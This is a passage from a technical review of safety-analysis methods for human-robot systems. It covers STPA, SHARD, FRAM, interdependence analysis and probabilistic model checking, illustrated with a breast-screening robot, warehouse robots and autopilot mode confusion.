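- Someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the context: the base receives permission to steer in any direction while the operator is drilling.
- A command comes too early, too late or out of order: the stop arrives after the base has reached the operator.
- A command ends too soon or lasts too long: the stop lifts while the operator is still within reach.

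Steering freely is correct in mode 1 and dangerous in mode 3, so the analyst has to list contexts as well as commands. Adriaensen and colleagues describe the context with six variables, such as whether the operator is near and whether the robot is in the expected mode. These variables allow 96 combinations, and the analyst would have to consider each one twice for every command, once with the command given and once with it withheld. Their published table covers only four or five combinations at a time, and they say a full check would need a model-checking program, which explores every combination automatically.

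Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one. This step relies heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

### Wrong beliefs in person and robot

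STPA can represent misreadings by people and by robots in the same way. Each controller has a process model, which is what it believes about the state of what it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's loss through such a model. When a touchdown signal arrived in flight, the computer's process model changed to "on the ground", and the computer disabled the thrusters. The command was correct given that belief, so checking only the rule linking the two would not have revealed the problem.

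*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) draws an airline pilot as the same kind of controller, with the pilot's beliefs in the place of the lander's software state. The pilot raised the nose after the aircraft sank below its approach path. The automatic throttle did not "wake up" to add power, so the engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft hit a sea wall.

A human-robot system has at least two process models: the operator's model of the robot's automation and the robot's model of the operator's behaviour. In the drilling example, the operator drills with their back to the base while the arm reaches over from behind. If the base wrongly steers in any direction instead of only sideways, it could creep towards an operator who still believes it is following the wall.

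Adriaensen and colleagues also found that an operator who sees a motionless base cannot tell whether it is in mode 2 or in a safety stop, because the base stands still in both. A safety stop can also hide a wrong mode or a bad position signal until someone releases the stop. They suggest letting the arm move freely in mode 2 but locking it during a safety stop, so that the operator can feel the difference. They also want any warning to appear at the handles, where the operator is standing.

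Analysts can take the same approach to a robot that detects its own uncertainty. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (Benali and Caleb-Solly, 2024) describes a robot that goes to fetch someone's medicine and finds several boxes. It cannot tell which one the person meant, and could bring all of them, do what it did last time or ask. If the process model includes the value "unknown", the analyst can write a constraint that the robot must not hand over a box until somebody has identified it. But asking the person is only a partial safeguard, because they may have poor sight or memory.

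The process model connects a wrong belief to a command, and the command to a hazard. It does not give the probability of each wrong belief, but an analyst who also has a perception error table could take the probability of the misreading from there.

For human operators, the analyst also has to explain how the wrong belief arose. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists three common sources: missing, late or unclear feedback; a mistaken idea of how the system works; and faulty outside information, such as a bad written procedure. Each source needs a different remedy. For example, a clearer display would do little to help a radiographer who was following the wrong instructions.

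### Analysing a robot for breast screening

Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that supports patients during breast X-rays. Patients have to hold awkward positions, which some people with reduced upper-body strength cannot do, and staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. MammoBot uses heat-sensing cameras to estimate the patient's posture and sensors in its wrists to measure force. Patients would use the robot only about once every three years, so the designers could not count on them getting practice with it.

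The team first drew up the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, advised on patients with limited mobility. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then contributed to the SHARD analysis. The paper lists their roles but not how many took part.

The procedure has eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. The team applied the SHARD guide words to these stages and the decisions between them, 18 points in all, skipping any guide word that made no sense at a given point. This produced 77 deviations.

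| Guide word | Example from MammoBot | Deviations | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not recognise a request to stop | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | The arms move without authorisation | 18 | 8 |
| Early | The arms move before all checks are complete | 12 | 7 |
| Late | The robot responds too slowly to a request to stop | 14 | 2 |
| Value | The software records the wrong body angles | 15 | 9 |
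| Total | | 77 | 33 |

"High" means a direct or credible path to serious consequences, such as injury, unsafe motion or unintended radiation. Of the other 44 deviations, the team rated 19 Medium, 11 Low and 14 an Annoyance. Acting early was much more dangerous than acting late. Ten of the 14 late deviations were only annoyances, and the two rated High were late stops, either after a fault or at someone's request. For this robot, waiting when in doubt is therefore usually safer. The exception is a stop command, the kind of command Uber's engineers had built a delay into.

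The team applied STPA only to people's commands and omissions, since SHARD had already covered the machine. They found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated High, and seven general errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much. They treated the patient as a controller alongside the radiographer, because a patient's movements and words also affect what the robot does. The radiographer's errors tended to involve timing, attention and interpretation, while the patient's tended to involve movement, discomfort, misunderstanding and difficulty communicating.

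Because the team divided the work this way, the totals of 77 and 35 do not show which method finds more. The division also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that many hazards come from bad timing and misread system states rather than broken components. The lists contain many examples of such hazards, but an analysis restricted to user errors was bound to find hazards without broken components.

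The team had started with 19 requirements and revised every one. They credited ten revisions to SHARD, four to STPA and five to both. They also added eight requirements, three from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. A few examples show how the design changed:

| Subject | Original requirement | After the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Respond to the radiographer within one second | Respond within one second, but only once all safety conditions hold |
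| Remote control | Let the radiographer position the arms remotely | Disable remote control during the X-ray and until the posture is valid and the patient is ready |
| Discomfort | Detect fatigue or discomfort with sensors | Also check with the patient before each X-ray and each major move |
| Who is in charge | None | Show at each stage whether the system or the radiographer decides when to proceed |

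### One command, from misreading to requirement

Suppose a patient is still settling into position when the software reports that it has detected her posture. The radiographer trusts the report and accepts it, which would be the right command if she had stopped moving. Because she hasn't, the software plans the robot arms' path from a posture she no longer has.

The STPA table lists motion planned from an unstable posture as an effect of too much trust in the automation, with a rating of High. In the SHARD analysis, the same sequence appears in the software's behavior. The software estimates the posture too early, computes the path too early, and starts moving the arms before the checks are complete. The team rated the early estimate Medium and the next two steps High, so the rating partly depends on how far along the sequence an analyst looks.

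The original requirement was that MammoBot should help the patient reach and hold the required posture to within 5 millimetres. It set no condition on when the arms could start. Under the revised version, they may assist only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and they must pause if it becomes unstable. Four of the new requirements add further protection:

- After any change of posture or interruption, the system must wait before planning a movement or allowing an X-ray.
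- The display must show when a posture reading is provisional or unstable.
- After an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement, the system must check the posture, the path and the patient's readiness again.
- The X-ray must stay locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time.

The radiographer can still accept a posture too early, but the software should no longer act on that acceptance. How well this works depends on the length of the wait, which the published requirements do not specify. A patient who is shifting slowly could pass the check if the wait is too short, but too long a wait will tire a patient who needs the robot because she cannot hold the position herself.

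A wait also won't catch a reading that is wrong but steady, as when the cameras consistently misjudge an arm that the X-ray machine partly hides. The SHARD analysis included a separate entry for wrongly detected postures, and the team recommended combining heat and depth sensing with confirmation by the radiographer. The second sensor may help more than the confirmation, since the original problem was that the radiographer trusted the software too much. Stefanakos and colleagues treat their requirements as a starting point for testing, because they based the analysis on a planned procedure and expert opinion, without observing MammoBot in clinical use.

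### Tracing a failure through two decision loops

STPA can show that a person might misread an automated recommendation, but analysts also need to ask what about the recommendation would mislead that person. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They build on earlier work that represents the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting (making sense of what was observed), deciding and acting. Information passes between the loops when one party observes the other's action.

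The analyst draws both loops, marks each point where information crosses between them, and goes through a general list of ways the exchange can fail. The next steps are to adapt those failures to the system in question and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects. Two sets of questions help the analyst find failures. One concerns how the person uses the machine's output: as the designer intended, in ways the designer did not intend, or not at all. The other concerns the machine:

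- **Accuracy:** how often is its output acceptable?
- **Bias:** do its errors follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same output?
- **Stability:** can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- **Uncertainty:** does it take account of doubtful inputs and report its own doubt?
- **Robustness:** how does it perform at the edge of its intended operating conditions, or just outside them?

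The questions about stability and uncertainty would both have been useful in Tempe.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They were inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the controller accepts the AI's recommendation or uses their own plan.

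The analysis focuses on the moment when the controller sees the recommendation. The recommendation might keep changing, take too long to understand, or make no sense to the controller. Larwood and colleagues trace the possible causes and effects of the last failure. Unusual traffic data at the edge of what the AI can handle could cause it (a failure of robustness), as could a sequence that changes with every small change in the data (a failure of stability). A controller who cannot understand the recommendation may accept it anyway. After several such experiences, the controller may start ignoring all recommendations, including good ones.

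The same failure can lead controllers to ignore the system or to accept bad advice from it, so training that encourages trust might reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Larwood and colleagues instead suggest training that matches trust to the system's actual ability, along with watching for unusual patterns in what controllers accept. To address the causes, they suggest a warning when the AI nears the edge of its operating conditions, though they admit this edge can be hard to detect. The example shows how an analyst would use the method, but it doesn't test the method on a real system, and the method leaves the details of the tracing to the analyst.

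### Hazards without probabilities

These methods can leave engineers with a long list of hazards and no indication of how likely each one is. MammoBot's designers had 33 deviations and 19 human commands rated High, based only on how serious and immediate the consequences would be. A misreading that happens every day could get the same rating as one that happens once in ten years, so engineers could not tell from the ratings which to fix first. Guiochet allows for estimates of likelihood in HAZOP-UML, but says they are "usually too complex or impossible to obtain".

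Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing probabilities would often be meaningless. Assigning a probability to a failure assumes that it occurs at random, and they argue that software and people do not fail at random. As an example of a misleading estimate, they cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. There is also a practical argument for doing without probabilities early on, because a new robot has no operating record and a rule such as "do not move until the posture is stable" is easy to add while the design is still on paper.

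Software may make the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises, but the situation can still occur at a measurable rate, as when people carry large panels into a robot cell. The argument about randomness is therefore too strong. The analysis of unsafe commands identifies what to measure, and the measured rates can help rank its results.

Ranking hazards matters less when a team can address every hazard on its list, as MammoBot's designers tried to do on paper. It becomes hard to avoid when a rule that prevents one hazard makes another worse, as Uber's one-second pause did. STPA could have shown that the pause was dangerous if the operator was not watching. To decide whether to keep it, Uber would also have needed to know how often false alarms occurred and how often operators looked away. MammoBot's waiting period involves a similar choice, and its designers could time volunteers to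 find out how long patients take to settle and how soon they tire.

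## Studying how people and robots adjust to each other

The MammoBot analysis was based on a planned procedure, but people at work rarely follow a plan exactly. They take shortcuts, work around missing equipment and learn what a machine will tolerate. Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep functioning as conditions change, think safety depends largely on these adjustments. They want analysts to find out how a job normally succeeds before asking how it might fail.

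In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a guide to the method he developed, Hollnagel (2018) argues that people make approximate adjustments at work because no procedure covers every detail of a job, and time, tools and information are usually short. These adjustments are nearly always close enough to get the work done, but occasionally the same adjustments lead to an accident. An investigator who bans the shortcut that preceded an accident may therefore ban something people need to do the job on ordinary days.

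This argument also makes "human error" a poor explanation. Suppose a worker steps in front of a robot and it hits them. Calling the step an error means that the outcome was bad, but doesn't explain why the worker took the step or why it was harmless a hundred times before. *Introduction to FRAM*, a page on the method's website, describes how explanations shifted in the 1990s from flaws in people to working conditions that push people into failing, and later to the idea that success and failure have the same source. That last idea probably doesn't explain every failure. A worn brake is not an adjustment, and streaming a television show doesn't seem to have helped the Tempe operator do her job.

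Researchers who study joint cognitive systems treat the person and the machine as one unit. They also note that giving a task to a robot changes the remaining tasks, so an analyst can't simply substitute a robot for a person. The analyst also has to distinguish how people actually do a job (work as done) from how managers, designers or regulators think they do it (work as imagined).

### Functions and couplings

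In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst begins by listing functions, the things that people, machines or organisations do to reach a goal. Each function has up to six aspects. For a warehouse worker who has to cross an aisle that robots use, they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for "cross the aisle" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The worker needs an item from the other side |
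| Output | What the function produces | The worker is in the robot's path |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The far side is clear |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Enough light to see the robot |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The rule to wait if a robot is within 3 metres |
| Time | Any time limit | The order is due in ten minutes |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. Checking the couplings also reveals gaps in a description. Hollnagel teaches the method with the instructions on a pot of instant noodles, which include pouring in boiling water. Boiling water is a resource, so some function has to produce it, but that function is missing from the instructions.

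The analyst next considers how each output could vary. In the simplest version, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The analyst then traces these variations through the couplings, because a later function may reduce or increase them. Functional resonance occurs when several everyday variations, each too small to count as a failure, coincide and have a large effect. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to reduce harmful variation and encourage useful variation.

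A complete FRAM diagram shows only which functions could affect which others. To study a particular event, the analyst works out which couplings were active under the conditions at the time. Hollnagel calls the result an instantiation of the model.

### A worker who learns to step in early

A made-up example shows how resonance could arise in the aisle. A robot approaches at 2 metres per second. When someone steps in front of it, it travels 0.4 metres during its 0.2-second reaction time and another 1 metre while braking at 2 m/s², so it stops in 1.4 metres. With a heavy load, it can brake at only 1.25 m/s² and needs 2 metres to stop.

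The robot brakes when the worker steps into the aisle, and the worker learns from its braking how much room to leave. At first the worker obeys the rule and crosses only when the robot is at least 3 metres away. But the robot always stops with room to spare, and waiting for it to pass wastes time, so over some months the worker starts crossing when the robot is closer.

| Robot's distance when the worker steps in | Light load | Heavy load |
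|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | Stops 1.6 metres short | Stops 1 metre short |
| 2.4 metres | Stops 1 metre short | Stops 0.4 metres short |
| 1.6 metres | Stops 0.2 metres short | Hits the worker at 1 metre per second |

If the worker stays in the robot's path, the collision can happen only if the gap is short and the load is heavy. Neither condition is a breakdown, and the worker has good evidence that 1.6 metres is enough, since most loads are light. A safety engineer who tests the robot against the written rule will find a metre to spare even with the heaviest load.

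Slowing heavily loaded robots to 1.5 metres per second would cut their stopping distance to 1.2 metres and prevent this collision. The slower speed would also give the worker new evidence that robots stop in time, so the gap could shrink again. An engineer who makes this change needs to keep measuring how people cross.

### What each party must observe, predict and direct

FRAM shows where a person and a robot depend on each other, and interdependence analysis examines what each dependence requires. The analysis comes from coactive design, in which engineers decide what to automate by looking at how people and machines will support each other. The analyst breaks a task into steps and lists the capacities each step needs, such as knowing where the robot is. The analyst then rates whether whoever performs the step has each capacity, and whether the other party could help. Green means the performer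 has the capacity, yellow means it has the capacity but isn't perfectly reliable, orange means it has some capacity but not enough, and red means it has none.

Where one party needs the other, the analyst considers three requirements. Observability means that each can see the other's relevant state, predictability that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan its own actions, and directability that each can influence what the other does. For the crossing, the requirements might be these:

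| | What the worker needs from the robot | What the robot needs from the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Whether it has detected them and how heavy its load is | Where they are, even behind a rack |
| Predict | How far it will travel before stopping | Whether they are about to step out |
| Direct | A way to stop it from the aisle | A way to make them wait, such as a light or sound |

The worker in the example can see the robot brake but cannot see how heavy its load is, so a lamp that shows when a robot needs more room might help.

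Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, apply the method to delivery robots that use machine learning to recognise a customer. On a screen, the user can follow a robot's location and planned route, check the recipient by eye, and cancel the delivery or take over. Nagy and Miller want to help US Navy weapons evaluators, who must inspect the code of any function they class as critical. Such inspection is impractical for machine learning. Adding a person lowers the function's classification, but it makes the robot safer only if that person can recognise the recipient and has time to act. Nagy and Miller also admit that the method's colour ratings are subjective.

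### A warehouse robot on the stairs

In *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective*, Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods and tried them on a hypothetical warehouse. In *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023) applied the combination to a real warehouse, where human pickers load robots that drive between the shelves.

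The researchers first used manuals and training material to build a model of the work as imagined. To learn how people did the work, they interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers for seven hours in total. They also watched the robot-assisted work for six hours and ordinary warehouse work for two, then checked the model in two more interviews with managers. Because of pandemic restrictions, a webcam replaced part of the on-site training.

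The analysis had five steps:

1. Build a FRAM model of the whole system from the documents.
2. Select the parts that staff found troublesome, add any functions staff wished they had, and score each coupling. A score of 1 meant that it worked well, 0.5 that it was unreliable or poor, and 0 that it was absent.
3. Record which person or machine performs each function.
4. Mark who needs help and who can give it, and trace how poor performance spreads.
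5. Wherever necessary help is missing, describe the gap in terms of observing, predicting and directing.

The part of the model that covered how pickers find a robot to load worked well. A picker could look for the robot's green light, read the suggested location on the last robot's screen, check a map on a monitor, or follow a supervisor to a busy zone or a particular order. If one source failed, another could replace it, except that the picker still needed the green light as final confirmation.

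The other part concerned an incident in which a robot drove off a staircase while nobody was nearby. Someone had rearranged the shelves, but nobody had updated the QR codes on them, which the robots used to establish their position. When an operator reset the robot by holding its reader up to one of these codes, it got the wrong position and later drove toward the stairs. The door to the stairs would have registered as an obstacle if closed, but it was open to let in fresh air during the pandemic. The robot's lidar did not scan below its own height, so it did not detect the drop.

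Adriaensen and colleagues conclude that no single one of these variations would have caused the fall. They recommend codes that people can read as well as robots, a cheap and sensible change that would let an operator notice a wrong code before resetting a robot. But they also attribute the incident to resonance instead of inadequate robot design. This is hard to accept, because their own remedy is a design change, and a sensor that detects drops would also have stopped the robot. They also don't explain why nobody updated the codes, listing forgetfulness, divided responsibilities and miscommunication as possible reasons without establishing which applied.

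The incident also doesn't show that FRAM can predict accidents, because the researchers already knew what had happened. An engineer could also draw a fault tree of it afterwards, with the wrong code, the open door and the undetected drop under one AND gate. FRAM would have an advantage if it led someone to include the ventilation policy before the incident, and only an analysis made in advance could test that.

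In the interviews, nobody could recall a robot hitting a person or an obstacle, and everyone trusted the robots to keep clear of people, even people who moved suddenly. Workers could learn from this record to step in early, as in the crossing example, but the study did not measure timing, so we don't know whether they had.

### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its user did not expect. The usual causes are the user's wrong beliefs about the machine and poor feedback from it, and surprises are most likely outside routine operation. Often the user is wrong about which mode the machine is in, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect.

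Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2022), in *Teaming with industrial cobots*, looked for such surprises in the drilling robot also used as an example for STPA. They had no access to the robot at work, so they based their scenario on a press release and a video. Even this small model had 23 functions. When the operator is gripping both handles in collaborative mode, switching on the drill unlocks the base. The operator may know that gripping the handles guides the arm, but not that it also helps set the mode.

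The researchers applied two other systems methods to the same scenario and found with all three that managing modes was central. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people supplied the scenario and did all three analyses. The recommendations to show the mode unmistakably and to teach operators which of their actions change it are still reasonable.

Surprises often involve wrong predictions by both the person and the robot. In the warehouse, the operator who reset the robot expected it to have its correct location afterwards, but the robot's software relied on the operator to present a code that matched the location. Neither could check the other, so both continued as if the reset had worked.

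### Stretching when surprised

Some events will fall outside any model. David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to extend what it can do when an event pushes it to its limits. Each person, machine or team has a limited range of responses. As that range runs out, others have to extend it by lending resources, changing priorities or lifting restrictions.

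*Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) applies the theory to an imaginary 85-year-old, Maggie, whose robot stops recognising obstacles while carrying her shopping through a mall. If only Maggie and the manufacturer's customer service can help, she may be stranded. She has more options if a security guard can move the robot and an experienced user can advise her, but somebody has to arrange this in advance, and the robot has to be light enough.

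They then suppose that the robot starts a fire, to illustrate three ways Woods thinks systems break down. The fire may spread faster than the robot's report can pass through an engineer to a manager. The robot may help some people reach an exit but lead them so slowly that it blocks others. Or it may run its usual diagnostics because it has no signal that its usual response no longer applies. Spare capacity costs money that could go toward preventing failures, and the paper offers no way to calculate how much is enough. Its guidelines are plausible, but the imaginary example does not test them.

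### Objections, tests and numbers

Critics can fairly object that the results of a FRAM analysis depend on who does it. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, say that its quality depends directly on the team of experts and the information they supply. Hollnagel himself advises beginners to work with an experienced user. *Strengths & Weaknesses*, another page on the method's website, presents the reliance on imagination as deliberate, since FRAM provides analysts with clues about where to look "but not with answers". That is a good defence of using FRAM to explore a workplace, but it doesn't help a manager who needs to know whether a robot is safe enough to switch on.

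FRAM is also hard to refute. If ordinary adjustments explain both success and failure, then any outcome seems to fit. Hollnagel replies that FRAM is a method for building models and contains no model of its own. The models built with it can still be wrong, and Grabbe and colleagues tested an existing one of overtaking by comparing its predictions with what happened in a driving simulator. They used signal detection theory, which weighs correct predictions against misses and false alarms. The model's predictive validity was limited, and they concluded that it would need changes before it could apply to other conditions. They also found weaknesses in their testing procedure, which they now recommend for calibrating models instead of validating them.

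This is one model of one driving task, so it is only weak evidence about FRAM's accuracy with robots, but it is a reason not to take FRAM's predictions on trust. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, includes guidance on the method, but official interest does not replace such tests.

Several researchers have tried to make FRAM more exact. Some have added fuzzy logic, which lets a computer work with vague categories such as "rather late". Others have used model checking on a FRAM model of air traffic management to find out whether it could violate safety requirements. Software can also check a diagram for missing or inconsistent couplings. These additions make the reasoning easier to check, but the results can still be wrong if the couplings are wrong.

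An engineer can't multiply the warehouse scores as if they were probabilities. A score of 0.5 covers both work that people do badly and work that they sometimes omit, and the outdated QR codes received 0.5 although the researchers thought they occurred only rarely. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest collecting data from sensors or devices that workers wear. For the crossing example, such data would show how close the robots are when people step out and whether the gap is shrinking. An engineer could then set a minimum gap, such as 2 metres for a heavily loaded robot, and slow the robots down before the gap gets that small.

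## Modelling person and robot together and computing what can happen

An analyst working by hand can follow only a few of the ways a person and a robot might affect each other, and even the drilling robot's commands had too many contexts to check on paper. With formal methods, a computer does the checking. The analyst describes the person, the robot and their surroundings in one mathematical model and states a property that should always hold, such as "the arm never moves while a hand is in the fixture". A program called a model checker then examines every behaviour the model allows. If the property can fail, the program prints a sequence of events that violates it.

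The main advantage of searching a model over testing is that the search can cover unusual orders of events, which accidents often need and testers may never try. A model can also include feedback between person and robot, which is hard to fit into a fault tree. The result applies only to the model, so the search can't find a hazard that depends on something the analyst left out.

### A pilot's wrong belief about an autopilot

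Some early work of this kind concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots can easily mistake the autopilot's mode. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, studied a flight guidance system for NASA. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, worked through an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

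In that incident, the captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to level off there using a function called altitude capture. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to a mode that levels off smoothly, which turned altitude capture off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This replaced the levelling-off mode with an ordinary climb, which now had no upper limit. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500.

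Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for which of four modes it is in and one for whether capture is on. A third represents a pilot's plausible belief that capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. Six rules cover what the pilot can select and what happens as the aircraft nears and reaches that altitude. The property to check is that the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the autopilot is going to level off. The variables allow only 16 combinations, and three events are enough to break the property: the pilot turns capture on, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode.

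Test pilots are more realistic than a third variable in a model, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than partially testing the real system. The model can even deliberately allow impossible behaviours. For example, Rushby's rules let an aircraft reach an altitude without first getting near it. A property that holds despite these extra behaviours also holds without them. If the property fails only because of them, the analyst has a false alarm and must add detail to the model.

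The method's weak point is that nobody can directly observe what the pilot believes. Rushby proposes taking plausible beliefs from training materials and human-factors specialists. A surprise that follows from one of these beliefs is a good reason to change the display or the training, but if the model finds none, pilots who believe something else may still be surprised. The simulator study had already revealed this surprise before Rushby built the model, and he says he doesn't know whether his rules match the real autopilot.

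### Mistakes by a person working beside a robot

A factory worker and the robot share a space, so the model also needs their positions. *SAFER-HRC* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that starts from a general model of a workplace and adapts it to a particular one. The model records the layout, the robot, the worker, the task and the known types of physical hazard. In the 2016 version, the worker always behaved as instructed. *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) added mistakes by the worker.

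Each hazard involves a part of the robot, a part of the body and a location, and has a risk level of 0, 1 or 2. The property is that whenever a risk reaches 2, a protective measure must bring it below 2 within a set number of time steps. The worker can make three types of error:

- **Time:** the worker repeats or omits an action, starts it early or late, stops it too soon, or does something unrelated.
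- **Space:** the worker stands in the wrong place or puts a tool there.
- **Goal:** the worker does the right action at the right time and place, but does it badly.

For example, a worker prepares fixtures on a pallet, then the robot moves in. If the worker keeps adjusting a fixture that is already in place, the robot's tool may hit the worker's hand. The checker prints such a sequence, and the engineer adds a measure such as slowing the robot near people, then runs the checker again. *Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, a short description of the method, describes it as an aid to human assessors, who still choose the protective measures.

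The model leaves out the reasons for an error, because a tired worker and an untrained one can both leave a hand in the wrong place. It also needs no human error probabilities, so analysts can use it where data are scarce. But if the modelled worker could make any number of errors, an injury would be possible in almost any workplace, and the search would become enormous. The 2019 model therefore limits the number of errors. If the limit is two, the checker won't find accidents that require three. It also examines only runs up to a chosen length, such as 30 time steps.

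The checker can also raise false alarms. Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler (2020), in *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration*, replayed its results in a 3D simulator. A robot arm on a moving platform fetched a part and handed it to a person who could walk around freely. In some cases the checker reported a hazard where the simulator showed nothing dangerous. The researchers suspect the cause is the model's coarse grid, which treats a gripper and an arm in the same block of space as if they might be touching. The two tools otherwise agreed, but this is only modest support for the model. The simulator was replaying runs that the checker had produced, so it could expose false alarms but was less likely to reveal hazards the checker had missed.

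A more detailed model of the worker might help to separate likely errors from unlikely ones. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys the options and finds that computer simulations of human thought are too large for a checker and lack the precise definitions it needs. Probabilities are easier to add, but they need suitable data. For instance, location data from phones can show that someone crossed a room, but not how they handed a part to a gripper.

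### Chance, choice and hidden states

A Markov chain is a model consisting of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The probabilities of all possible moves from a state add up to one. They depend only on the current state, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of that state.

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, trying again and giving up are equally likely. If *p* is the probability of eventual success, then *p* = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84. A model checker solves the same kind of equation for every state in a much larger model.

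A Markov decision process adds choices. In some states several actions are possible, and each has its own probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing among them. With a fixed policy, the process behaves as a Markov chain and has a single probability of harm. If nobody has specified the policy, the checker can calculate the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies, Pmin and Pmax. For Pmax, it gives each harmful state the value 1 and finds the smallest values for the other states that satisfy

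*x*(*s*) = the largest, over all actions *a*, of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *x*(*s′*)

Here P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and the sum covers every possible next state. One way to find the values is to start all the others at zero and apply the equation repeatedly until they settle. For Pmin, the checker takes the smallest sum over the actions instead of the largest.

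The difference between Pmax and Pmin measures how much unpredictability in the robot's action selection affects the probability of harm. If both are 50 percent, harm is still a matter of chance, but the robot's choices don't change its probability. The measure depends on what the observer knows, because anyone who knows the robot's rule for choosing actions can put it into the model and make the two values equal.

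Designers can also leave choices open in a model and search for a good policy for making them. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models a cell at a British company where an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder. When the operator comes too close, the safety controller can slow the robot, stop it or switch off the welder. Software searches the possible policies for one that meets the safety requirements and performs well on other criteria, such as productivity. The model also includes dangers that the controller has not detected, for example because of a faulty range finder.

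In a partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker cannot tell some states apart. A robot may observe that its camera has reported "ready" but not whether the person is ready. Its policy can use only what it has observed. This restriction matters when calculating Pmin and Pmax, because without it the best policy could wait whenever the camera is wrong, which no real robot could do.

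These models have a separate place for each kind of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | How the model represents it |
|---|---|
| What happens by chance | Probabilities of moving between states |
| Whether a reading is right | A hidden true state and a perception error table |
| Which action the robot or person will choose | Several possible actions in one state |
| What a probability really is | A range instead of one value |

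*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a review of the field's applications, describes models that represent this uncertainty about the probabilities. It also cites an analysis of a pharmacy's procedures that put human error rates from a reliability method into a Markov chain. The older tables of error probabilities can therefore still be useful, if they hold for the workplace being modelled.

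### A robot that misreads whether someone is ready

Suppose a robot hands over a part once per cycle, and the person is not ready in 10 percent of cycles. The robot looks at the person and moves if its software reports "ready". Its perception error table might be:

| True state | Software reports "ready" | Software reports "not ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Not ready | 0.20 | 0.80 |

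To turn this table into transition probabilities, the analyst multiplies each row by the probability of that true state:

| What happens next | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The person is ready and the robot moves | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| The person is ready and the robot waits | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |
| The person is not ready and the robot moves | 0.1 × 0.20 | 0.020 |
| The person is not ready and the robot waits | 0.1 × 0.80 | 0.080 |

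The robot moves too soon in 2 percent of cycles, and when it does, the person fails to stop it 30 percent of the time. Harm is therefore possible in 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent, of cycles. Over 100 independent cycles, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45 percent.

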